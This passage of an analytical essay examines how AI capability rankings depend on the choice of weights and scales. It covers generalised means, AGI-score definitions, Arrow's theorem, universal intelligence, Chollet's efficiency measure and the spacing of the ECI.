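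If hacking were an ability that the company had to pay for separately, the second version should have done far worse, so this result would count against the contingent explanation. It would be weaker support for the deep one, because hacking requires a good deal of ordinary programming and knowledge of how networks work, which the second version would still have learned. Thomson would have expected the same result, since a model that loses only the few small abilities unique to hacking should still do well on a test that mostly uses the same abilities as programming. To favour a single ability over this kind of overlap, somebody would have to remove everything related to a subject and find that the model still did well at it.

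## How much do the rankings depend on which abilities count, and for how much?

If a model's abilities overlap only partly, anyone who ranks models by a single score has to decide how to combine those abilities. Some rankings survive every such decision and others don't. Three invented systems, each with a score out of 100 for writing and for planning, are enough to show the difference:

| System | Writing | Planning | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lower score |
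|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 65 | 60 | 55 | 40 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 50 | 30 | 40 | 39 | 38 | 30 |

C is worse than A and B at both writing and planning, so people who disagree about how much planning matters will still rank it last, as long as they give both abilities positive weight. A and B each dominate C, meaning that each is at least as good as C on every ability and better on some.

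Different weightings may rank A and B differently. A scores 90 at writing and 40 at planning, while B scores 60 at both. If writing has weight w and planning has the rest, A's average is 90w + 40(1 − w), so A leads only if w is above 0.4. That threshold is 20/(20 + 30), because A is 20 points behind at planning and 30 ahead at writing.

### Can a strength make up for a weakness?

With equal weights, the winner depends on how we combine the scores. A wins on the arithmetic mean (the ordinary average). The geometric mean, the square root of the two scores multiplied together, gives A √(90 × 40), or 60, which ties with B. The harmonic mean, 2 divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, gives A 2 / (1/90 + 1/40), or about 55, so B wins. If only the lower score counts, B wins by 20 points.

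All of these rules belong to one family, the generalised means. For n scores:

M_p = ((x₁^p + … + xₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest score. The lower p is, the less a strength can make up for a weakness. C stays last throughout, because raising a system's scores never lowers any of these means.

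The choice of mean also determines the scale on which scores are compared. Ranking by the geometric mean gives the same order as ranking by the average of the scores' logarithms, so a rise from 20 to 40 counts as much as a rise from 40 to 80.

### An average of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of factor analyses of human tests. To prioritise breadth, the paper gives each of ten domains 10% of the score, and a total of 100% means AGI. The table shows the paper's results as a percentage of the maximum in each domain.

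| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| **AGI score** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 in seven domains and the same in three, so no weighting of the domains can put GPT-4 ahead. But the weights do affect the size of GPT-5's lead, which would be almost zero if memory and speed counted for nearly everything and almost 70 points if reasoning did.

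The boundaries between domains also affect the scores. Long-term memory counts for 20% of the total because storage and retrieval are separate domains. If we merged them and gave the nine remaining domains equal weight, GPT-5 would score 61% and GPT-4 28%.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call their weights "one of many possible configurations" and warn that the total could mislead, because a system could score 90% without being able to store any new memories. They recommend reporting the whole profile. As of August 2026, they still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, so newer models have no official score. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better than GPT-5 when running as an agent, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100%.

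A system scores 100% only if it gets full marks in every domain, so recognising that score doesn't require weights. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reads the definition this way, as requiring parity across the whole profile. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a similar test, in which researchers compare a system with a sample of people on ten mental faculties and check whether it is above the median on all ten. They still have to combine the tasks within each faculty, but they don't have to weigh one faculty against another. However, the test can't rank two systems that fall short on different faculties.

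### Penalising uneven profiles

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets excellent reading make up for having no long-term memory. He recalculated the scores with generalised means, from p = 1 down to p = −1, and averaged the results over that range to measure "coherence".

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27 | 58 |
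| p = 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Average over the range | 7 | 24 |

He gives GPT-5's ordinary average as 58%, the figure in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64*, but the published table adds up to 57%. GPT-5 stays ahead on the coherence measure, as it must because it dominates GPT-4, but its score is more than three times GPT-4's, compared with about twice on the ordinary average.

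The low scores depend heavily on how Fourati treats zeros. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so he replaces each one with about a millionth of full marks. That gives GPT-5 its 16%. If he had used 1% of full marks instead, GPT-5 would have scored about 39%, and no memory test is precise enough to tell which replacement is right. Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30% on memory storage. Its arithmetic mean is only three points higher, but its geometric mean is about 55%. He takes the large rise in coherence as a sign that modest improvements to the weakest abilities matter most, but much of the rise comes from the size of the number that replaced the zero.

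Averaging over many values of p doesn't remove the choice either, because somebody has to pick the range. In the invented example, A scores 60.1 and B scores 60 with Fourati's range. If the range went down to −2, B would score higher than A.

Fourati adds that GPT-5's 24% is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. The similarity is weak support, because the percentage of puzzles a model solves depends on how hard the designers made them.

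His better argument is that a weakness in one ability can limit others. In people, poor working memory limits reasoning, and a complex machine can fail because of one bad component. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) similarly say in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that a full system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link, although Khoja helped write the definition that uses the ordinary average. Taken literally, that would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero and hide all the progress between them.

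Strengths sometimes make up for weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers give a model a whole codebase to read at the start of a session, using its large working memory in place of long-term storage, and give it a search tool to make up for unreliable recall. Relying on working memory is enough for an afternoon's programming but not for a project that takes weeks. The right value of p therefore depends on the task, and a general score has to cover many tasks.

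The dispute matters less near the top of the scale. Khoja estimates a 50% chance that a company will release a model with an AGI score above 95% by the end of 2028. With ten equally weighted domains, a model that averages 95% can't score below 50% in any of them. Its geometric mean must be at least 93%, so his forecast would hardly change if the score used the stricter geometric mean.

### Merging rankings without comparing amounts

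One way to avoid deciding how many points of planning are worth a point of writing is to use majority voting, with each test's ranking of the models counted as a vote. But majority voting can produce a circle. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from real results on a test of formal logic, using three older models. GPT-4 was the most accurate, followed by Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Qwen1.5 was the fastest, followed by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 gave the shortest answers, followed by GPT-4 and Qwen1.5. Two of the three rankings put GPT-4 above Qwen1.5, two put Qwen1.5 above GPT-3.5, and two put GPT-3.5 above GPT-4. Gordienko and colleagues found circles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects they searched.

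In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem is not specific to majority voting. If there are at least three models and two criteria, no method of merging rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent overall ranking from any combination of individual rankings.
- If every criterion puts one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- No single criterion always decides the result.
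- The order of two models depends only on how the criteria order those two, not on which other models are present.

A popular method that awards points by rank on each ability breaks the last condition. In the invented example, the top system on each ability gets 2 points, the next gets 1 and the last gets none, so A and B tie on 3. If we add a system D that scores 70 for writing and 20 for planning, the points become 3, 2, 1 and 0. D ranks between A and B at writing and last at planning, so A now has 5 points and B has 4, although neither has changed and D is worse than A at both abilities. Gordienko and colleagues found that adding Llama 2 to a list of 15 models reversed the order of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5 on a history test. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

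Arrow's theorem covers only methods that use the order of the models and ignore how far apart their scores are. Averages use the scores themselves, so A's 65 and B's 60 stay the same whatever other systems join the table. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) checked this in *Vote'n'Rank* by adding systems one at a time to the leaderboard of GLUE, an older collection of language tests. New systems never changed the order of two earlier ones under the average, but they did so about eight times per run under points for places.

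An average, though, treats a point on one test as worth a fixed number of points on another, so we avoid Arrow's result by supplying the weights that the voting method was meant to do without. Standardising the scores first, as in principal component analysis, doesn't fully solve this. Adding a model to the table changes each test's average and spread, which can again change the order of the other models.

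Voting can also work if the criteria disagree in an orderly way. For example, models might be lined up from the smallest and fastest to the largest and most accurate, with each criterion ranking one point on the line highest and models lower the further they are from it in either direction. Economists call such rankings single-peaked. In 1948 Duncan Black showed that majority voting then gives a consistent order, provided the number of criteria is odd.

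Gordienko and colleagues looked for such patterns in almost 200,000 combinations of models, criteria and subjects. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 94% of them, compared with 67% for random rankings. It always did so when all three criteria measured accuracy, and did so 81% of the time when one measured accuracy and two measured efficiency. But the accuracy measures differ only in how strictly they match the wording of an answer, so using three of them is close to counting one criterion three times, and the resulting ranking can leave out most of what matters.

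### People and models on one scale

The rule for combining task scores has an especially large effect on where humans rank among machines. Rofin and colleagues found that the human entry on GLUE rose by up to 13 places, out of 30 systems, when they replaced the average with other rules. It came second under two of these rules because it had the best results on several tasks.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, tried to place people on the scale behind the ECI by treating groups of them as if they were models. Using all 38 benchmarks, it found that average people came out as more capable than experts in their own fields, partly because data was missing. Average people had no scores on the hardest tests and had mostly taken tests of common sense and simple puzzles, which are easy for people but hard for AI, so their capability estimate was high. When the researchers filled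 some gaps with estimates, most of the expert groups ranked above the average person.

More data would not remove the whole problem, because people and models find different things hard. Average people scored 77% on the first ARC-AGI puzzles and 100% on VPCT, a visual test. On GPQA Diamond, the difficult science questions, people with or working towards a PhD in another field scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing. Many models have the reverse pattern. GPT-5.1, for example, scored 88% on GPQA Diamond but only 18% on ARC-AGI-2. People therefore rank higher against models when the puzzles count for more, and lower when the science questions do.

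The lab got the expected order by dropping eight benchmarks, most of which people find easy. On the remaining technical and scientific tests, the scores were:

| Group or model | Estimated capability |
|---|---|
| Average person | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 |
| Expert in the field | 2.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.54 |
| GPT-5 | 2.81 |
| Committee of experts | 2.97 |
| Top performer | 4.53 |

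By this measure, GPT-5 had overtaken individual experts on the 30 benchmarks that remained after the lab removed tests on which people had an advantage.

The lab's researchers then built the four-axis ECI mentioned earlier, which estimates four abilities instead of one. By the end of August 2026, the best models were above every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning. They had probably passed the average person, but not the experts, at solving abstract puzzles. They were about level with skilled generalists at long practical tasks. There was no useful comparison for the fourth ability, answering older kinds of exam question, because nobody had run those tests on the newest models.

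These results are tentative. The researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test and test-taker, so they had to assume, among other things, that an expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist on every ability. Even then, four of their ten runs gave a different answer about where people stood. But on the main estimate, neither experts nor the best models were ahead on every ability, so whether AI had overtaken experts depended on the weights.

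### Large gaps and close rivals

Defenders of a single score can reply that weights hardly matter when abilities are strongly correlated. This is largely right for models. Suppose ten standardised tests all correlate at 0.7, about the level Epoch AI found between benchmarks. If one person weights them equally and another counts five of them double, the two sets of overall scores correlate at 0.998. Even if one person uses only the first five tests and the other only the last five, the correlation is 0.92.

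On a scale where both overall scores have a standard deviation of 10, counting half the tests double typically changes the gap between two models by about one point, and using entirely different tests changes it by five or six. Neither change would reorder two models 30 points apart, but even the double counting could reorder two that are one point apart.

Both situations occur on the ECI, which has its own scale. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 126, with a 90% interval from 121 to 130, far below Claude Fable 5 at 162.5. GPT-5.5 Pro is at 161.7, less than a point behind Fable 5, with an interval from 159 to 165.

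Fourati's second data set, which covers four models released in 2025, shows the same contrast. Google DeepMind published the results, and its own Gemini 3 Pro led on 16 of the 17 benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led by one point on the other, a coding test called SWE-bench Verified. If the other 16 benchmarks counted equally, SWE-bench Verified would need more than 94% of the total weight to put Claude first. Since Google DeepMind chose the benchmarks, a different selection might have been less favourable to Gemini.

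GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were much closer. GPT-5.1 had the higher arithmetic mean (58.2 to 56.5) but the lower geometric mean (39.7 to 42.3). The order reverses because of ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of understanding what is on a computer screen, where GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Claude 36.2%. Without that test, GPT-5.1 is ahead on both means.

The ranking of newer models also changes from task to task. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on analysing data from particle physics experiments, and no model leads on every task. Its overall score averages all of a model's attempts, which is another choice about how to combine results. On one task, Claude Opus 5.5's attempts averaged 49% of the score of an expert's analysis, while its best attempt reached 89%. A laboratory that can run an analysis many times and recognise the best one might reasonably rank models by their best attempts instead.

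The defence based on correlation fails when models are compared with people. Correlations calculated from models describe how models differ from one another. They don't imply that a person who solves puzzles as well as a model will also know as much science. So even if abilities are highly correlated among models, a comparison between models and people could depend almost entirely on the weights.

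That dependence may not last, because models are improving at tasks people find easy. In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard version. If models overtake people on every ability that anyone wants to count, they will rank above people under any weighting, as A and B do above C.

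## Can a definition of intelligence fix the weights without a choice?

Hendrycks and colleagues gave ten human abilities equal weight and admitted that other weights were possible. A theory of intelligence might do better if it determined how much each task should count. Any such theory has to account for the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no method is better than another when all possible problems count equally.

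### No free lunch

Suppose a system sees three digits, each 0 or 1, and has to predict the fourth. One system always predicts that the fourth digit will match the third, and another always predicts that it will differ. Each system is right about 8 of the 16 possible four-digit sequences. A cleverer rule would do no better, because any three digits can be followed by 0 or 1, and a rule that is right about one of those sequences is wrong about the other.

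David Wolpert published the first general theorems of this kind in the 1990s, some about learning from examples and others about searching for the best solution to a problem. As Wolpert (2020) explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, a search method that beats random search on some problems must lose by as much on the rest. The theorems also apply to how scientists choose between methods. Scientists usually test several methods on held-back data and keep the one that does best, but averaged over all possible problems, keeping the one that does worst would work just as well.

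Nobody would weight all problems equally, because everybody assumes that some are likelier than others. A method's expected performance is the average of its scores on different problems, each weighted by the probability of meeting that problem. So anyone who says that one system is better than another in general relies on some weighting, even if they never state it.

### Does the world supply the weights?

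The usual reply is that the real world is not an even mixture of all possible problems. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, point out that most possible data are random noise, from which nobody can learn anything. At most about one random string of digits in 500 can be shortened by ten bits, while real datasets usually compress a great deal because they contain patterns. Neural networks also favour simple patterns. GPT-3 was more likely to produce simple number sequences than complicated ones, as were untrained language models. Networks designed for vision even learned from tables of data on airline delays and clicks that the researchers had rearranged into images.

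Igel and Toussaint make a similar point about search in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. If the problems in a set are equally likely, all search methods perform equally well on average only when shuffling the values of any problem's possible solutions always produces another problem in the set. Sets of practical problems are unlikely to have this property.

These are good reasons to think that some systems can be better than others across most of the problems people care about, but they don't determine how much each problem should count. Wolpert stresses that showing the world is uneven does not show which method to use. The system that predicts repetition will do well if the digits record whether it is raining each minute, while the other system will do well if they record which side a pendulum is on at each end of its swing. Both sequences have simple patterns,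 so a preference for patterns can't decide between the two systems. Law and mathematics also have plenty of structure, but that doesn't determine how to weigh one against the other.

We could instead weight each problem by how often it occurs. But a hospital and a software company have different problems, and counting requests would give different weights from counting the hours or money spent on them. As with a price index, we first have to decide whose problems to measure.

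### Weighting problems by simplicity

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) is the most ambitious attempt to avoid this decision. It condenses a collection of definitions of intelligence into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment responds to those actions with observations and rewards. In one example, somebody tosses two coins and the agent earns a dollar if it correctly guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, its best strategy is always to guess one head.

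Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer could simulate, as long as its total reward is never more than 1. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have the same weight. They define the universal intelligence of an agent π as:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them in a loop, while a trillion random digits almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the digits themselves can print them. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a complexity of 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one with a complexity of 20 bits.

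Legg and Hutter give simple environments the most weight because they want to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They give the example of an intelligence test that asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces these four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth. We answer 10 because the rule "add two" is simpler. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

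The formula gives sensible results in some cases. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it can only play chess, which is just one fairly complex environment. A basic program that records which actions have earned rewards would score higher. Legg and Hutter don't know where people would rank, because our brains are quite specialised for processing sensory information.

However, the weights have little to do with what people want from AI. A realistic simulation of a law office would need a much longer program than a coin-guessing game. If it needed 1,000 more bits, it would count 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less, so a tiny advantage at the guessing game would outweigh any advantage at law. Nobody can calculate the exact score either, because no procedure can find the shortest program in every case. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) acknowledges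 that this makes it hard to build a practical test.

### Two machines, two rankings

The length of a program also depends on the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter measure length on a "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program. Switching to another machine changes every K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two, but a difference of a few bits can reverse a ranking.

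Suppose one game rewards an agent for repeating the previous signal, and another rewards it for giving the opposite signal. On machine 1, the shortest program for the "same" game is 3 bits long and the shortest for the "opposite" game is 5 bits. On machine 2, these lengths are swapped. Agents P and Q do equally well in all other environments, so we can ignore those environments when comparing them.

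| | Weight on machine 1 | Weight on machine 2 | P's reward | Q's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Same" game | 1/8 | 1/32 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| "Opposite" game | 1/32 | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

On machine 1, P scores 0.8/8 + 0.2/32, or 0.106, and Q scores 0.4/8 + 0.6/32, or 0.069. On machine 2, P scores 0.050 and Q scores 0.088. Each machine needs only a two-bit translation program to run the other's programs, yet P ranks as more intelligent on machine 1 and Q does on machine 2.

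Legg and Hutter knew that the order of agents could change in this way, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machines were simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how large it can be. They choose a reference machine that gives 99.9% of the total weight to a single environment, in which one first action brings full reward forever and another brings none. Every agent then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action. By changing which action earns the reward, they can put almost any agent near the top, including one that does nothing.

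They can also put AIXI near the bottom. AIXI is a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward, calculated with the same simplicity weights as the formula. It gets the highest possible score if it is scored on its own reference machine, but it can get nearly the lowest score on another. Leike and Hutter conclude that this kind of intelligence is "entirely subjective", even though Hutter had helped to invent the measure.

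Dominance makes some rankings independent of the weights, but Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. For any agent, there is an environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes anything else. One AI model can therefore dominate another only on a limited set of tasks, and someone has to choose that set.

Leike and Hutter themselves call the machines in these proofs unnatural. If researchers could identify the natural reference machine, most of the problem would disappear. They could allow only machines that need short translation programs to and from a standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid this choice by asking how easily each machine can simulate the others and looking for a stable set of weights over all machines, but he found that no such set exists.

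### Measuring how fast a system learns

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, thinks measuring skill is the wrong approach, because developers can raise a system's skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, which is evidence that she could learn other things, but a chess program may lack that ability because its programmers worked out how it should play. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a stated scope of tasks, taking account of its prior knowledge, its experience and how far each task differs from what it has already encountered.

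Chollet's definition corrects one serious distortion in benchmark averages, which count the same test score equally whether a model practised on a million similar questions or a hundred. Under his definition, the model that practised less ranks higher.

But someone still has to specify the scope. Suppose system E needs 10 practice games to become competent at a new board game and 1,000 lessons to learn a new language, while system F needs 40 games and 400 lessons. E learns games four times as efficiently, but F learns languages two and a half times as efficiently. Which system is more intelligent depends on the relative weight given to games and languages.

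Prior knowledge raises a similar difficulty. If F's developers built in the rules of grammar, we should give F less credit for learning languages quickly. To decide how much less, we need to know what F started with and how much it helped. This is hard to work out for built-in grammar rules, and harder for a model that was trained on much of the internet.

Chollet made these choices openly when he designed ARC, the first of the ARC-AGI puzzle sets. He listed the knowledge that the puzzles assume and kept it as close as possible to what people have from birth. He describes ARC as a test of a "human-like form" of intelligence. That is a sensible choice for comparing AI with people, but a test that assumed different knowledge would be fairer to other systems and could rank them differently.

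### Is there such a thing as general intelligence?

In December 2025 two leading AI researchers argued in public about whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, who was about to leave his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told a podcast that the idea was "complete BS". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he thinks human intelligence is highly specialised. He gives the example of chess, where people are far worse than computers because they can't remember enough possible moves. He added, in remarks quoted by Fast Company (2025), that people seem general to themselves only because they can't imagine the problems that are beyond them.

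Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that the no-free-lunch theorem forces any finite system to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he argued that brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines and so could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also gave more weight to people having invented chess than to how well they play it.

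LeCun and three co-authors answered him two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, people's limited time, memory and attention let them handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They want researchers to aim instead for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to learn to beat people at anything people can do and to learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new tasks.

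The kind of generality in Hassabis's argument doesn't help us rank systems, because an old home computer could also run any program if it had enough time and memory. To compare it with the best AI models, we have to ask how much time, memory and data each one needs for particular tasks, and then decide which tasks matter.

Goldfeder and colleagues' argument also has a gap. They use the no-free-lunch theorem to reject definitions that cover every computable task, including Legg and Hutter's. But Legg and Hutter had already pointed out that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because it doesn't weight all environments equally. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer specialists, since a specialist is no better than any other system when all problems count equally.

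AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is better evidence for Goldfeder and colleagues, because it succeeded by concentrating on one task. They think a system that both predicted protein shapes and folded laundry would probably be worse at each than a specialist. Goldblum and colleagues observe that single neural network designs have replaced many specialised methods. Both groups could be right, because the same design can be good for many subjects even if developers get the best results by training a separate model for each.

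The new definition also leaves its weights open. Goldfeder and colleagues limit it to tasks with "utility" to avoid counting endless useless ones, but they leave others to define utility, suggesting economic value or social agreement as options. These two measures could rank systems very differently, because caring for a sick relative may matter a great deal to society and earn nothing.

Neither LeCun nor Hassabis has changed his basic position. In January 2026 Hassabis said that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence, according to Fortune (2026), which implies that he still considers it a meaningful target. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports LeCun's view that a system shows real intelligence when it solves new problems without training for them. That is close to Chollet's idea, and somebody must again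 choose the new problems.

Both men accept that a finite system does better on some problems than on others. They disagree mainly about whether the range of problems people can handle is wide enough to be called "general".

### Measuring generality instead

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) identify three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI: generality, that systems should do well at many tasks; stability, that a fixed set of tasks can represent ability; and realism, that a real trait called intelligence produces the scores. They think evaluators need only generality, and they would drop the word "intelligence".

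They define a model's generality as its expected performance on tasks drawn from a distribution Q:

E(M) = average of f_M(t), with each task t drawn from Q

Here f_M(t) is model M's score on task t, from 0 to 1. This definition doesn't require a hidden cause, so it would make sense even if every ability were separate. It also lets evaluators add new tasks as people find new uses for AI. But Q is a set of weights. If 60% of the tasks in Q are coding problems, coding gets 60% of the weight. Dhar and colleagues ask for a diverse and representative sample of tasks, which leaves open what the sample should represent.

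They illustrate their argument with three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The engineer who aims for generality trains a robot on all three sports, and it succeeds. The one who assumes stability picks only handball and badminton, so the robot fails at polo. But the first robot did better because its engineer included polo. If the robots had also had to swim, neither engineer would have prepared a robot for every sport.

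Dhar and colleagues also prove a guarantee about a model's performance on new tasks, whose margin of error shrinks by a factor of about √n when the model is tested on n tasks instead of one. With 25 tasks, the margin would be about a fifth as large. This is a good reason to use many tasks, but the guarantee covers only new tasks drawn from the same Q.

They offer a second measure meant to depend less on the choice of tasks. They arrange tasks by difficulty, plot how a model's success falls as difficulty rises, and calculate how widely the successes spread along the difficulty scale. Generality is 1 divided by this spread. The aim is to give higher scores to models that fail only on tasks beyond a certain difficulty than to models that fail unpredictably.

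The formula doesn't do this. Suppose one model solves every task up to difficulty 3 and nothing harder, and another solves every task up to difficulty 6. The first has a spread of 1.5 and a generality of 0.67, while the second has a spread of 4.2 and a generality of 0.24. The second model can do everything the first can and more, yet its generality score is lower. A better formula might correct this, but somebody would still have to decide how to measure the difficulty of legal and mathematical questions on the same scale.

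### Where the choice goes

Each definition removes some choices and leaves others:

| Definition | What nobody has to choose | What somebody still has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | A list of tasks and a weight for each | The reference machine, and simplicity as the basis for weights |
| Efficiency in acquiring skills (Chollet) | How much credit to give for skill bought with extra practice | The scope of tasks and what counts as prior knowledge |
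| Superhuman adaptable intelligence (Goldfeder and colleagues) | A fixed checklist of skills | Which tasks are useful |
| Generality (Dhar and colleagues) | A permanent set of tasks, or a hidden trait to explain the scores | The mixture of tasks and, for the second measure, the scale of difficulty |

Some of these choices are easier to defend than others. An employer choosing an AI system has no reason to prefer one reference machine to another, but it can say which tasks its staff do and how long they spend on them. If it decides to weight tasks by working time, it can use those hours as the weights. The resulting ranking would be a fact about how well the systems suit that employer, and another employer could rank the same systems differently.

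## Do equal steps on a capability scale mean equal gains in capability?

A score can rank models correctly without showing how far apart they are. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, published in August 2026, Lewis argues that this is true of every current measure of AI capability. He starts from two well-known charts. The best models improve along a fairly straight line on the ECI, but exponentially on METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. He thinks the two charts show the same progress on differently spaced scales, and that we have no reason to call either spacing the true one.

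Suppose we use an exam to find out who is better at mathematics. We have to infer skill at answering exam questions from the marks, and mathematical ability from that skill. A higher mark is evidence of greater ability even if both inferences are rough, but equal differences in marks represent equal differences in ability only if both are almost exact. Lewis compares this to speed in football. Faster players are better, other things being equal, and we can measure speed precisely, but footballing ability doesn't rise in proportion to speed.

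### The assumed curve behind the ECI

The distances between ECI scores depend on the index's link function, the S-shaped curve that connects capability with benchmark scores. When Ho and colleagues replaced the curve with a straight line that goes flat at 0% and 100%, the fit was about equally good (the line accounted for 86.8% of the variation in scores and the curve for 86.4%), so benchmark results don't single out the curve. Yet on a single benchmark, the curve makes going from 88% to 98% about as large a gain in capability as going from 50% to 88%, while the line makes it only about a quarter as large.

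Lewis regards this as a minor problem. The two shapes are similar in the middle of the range, so switching between them would mostly change small gaps between models, not the overall trend. Even replacing each ECI score with the model's rank gives a similar chart, because scores and ranks correlate at about 0.97. But rank is a bad measure of how much capability has increased, because the same improvement raises the top rank by one if a company releases it as a single upgrade and by ten if the company releases it in ten small steps.

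His main objection is that the ECI gives every benchmark the same shape of curve, only shifted and stretched. Suppose models X, Y and Z score 27%, 50% and 73% on one benchmark and 12%, 27% and 50% on another. The ECI can fit both sets of scores by placing the models at 0, 1 and 2. If each benchmark can have its own rising curve, as in Mokken scaling, we can move Z to 10 and redraw both curves to match. Every predicted score stays the same, but the step from Y to Z is now nine times the step from X to Y. We still can't move Z below Y, because Z did better on both benchmarks. The results therefore fix the order of the models but not the distances between them.

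The ECI assumes that all AI benchmarks share one shape, which Lewis doubts. The assumption matters because people keep writing new benchmarks to separate the latest models. If AI progress slowed while new benchmarks became sensitive to smaller differences, scores could keep rising at the same pace. The ECI's method can distinguish this from steady progress only because of that assumption.

Even if the benchmarks' curves share a common shape, an ECI point raises the odds of success by a larger factor on benchmarks with steep slopes than on those with shallow ones. Researchers could make this factor the same by selecting benchmarks with equal slopes. Lewis accepts that this would give a real unit, but it would be a unit of success at benchmark questions, which would be as loosely linked to ability as before.

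He also mentions a puzzle that Michell raised. If every question had a sharp threshold, with all models above it succeeding and all below it failing, the results would show only the models' order. The scale's distances between models therefore depend on chance in the answers. It is odd for a scale to lose its units as its questions become more precise. But Lewis notes that a gradual rise in the chance of success may carry real information that a sharp threshold would discard.

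Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear and says that a change in the slope of the trend means faster or slower progress. It adds that other things people care about need not rise in step with the index, and its benchmark data include an example. On a mock mathematics competition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (ECI 130) scored 7%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (139) scored 58%, and GPT-5 (150) scored 87%. On the first three tiers of FrontierMath, the same models scored 1%, 3% and 25%. The two steps on the index are similar in size, but the first brought the larger gain on the competition and the second brought the larger gain on FrontierMath.

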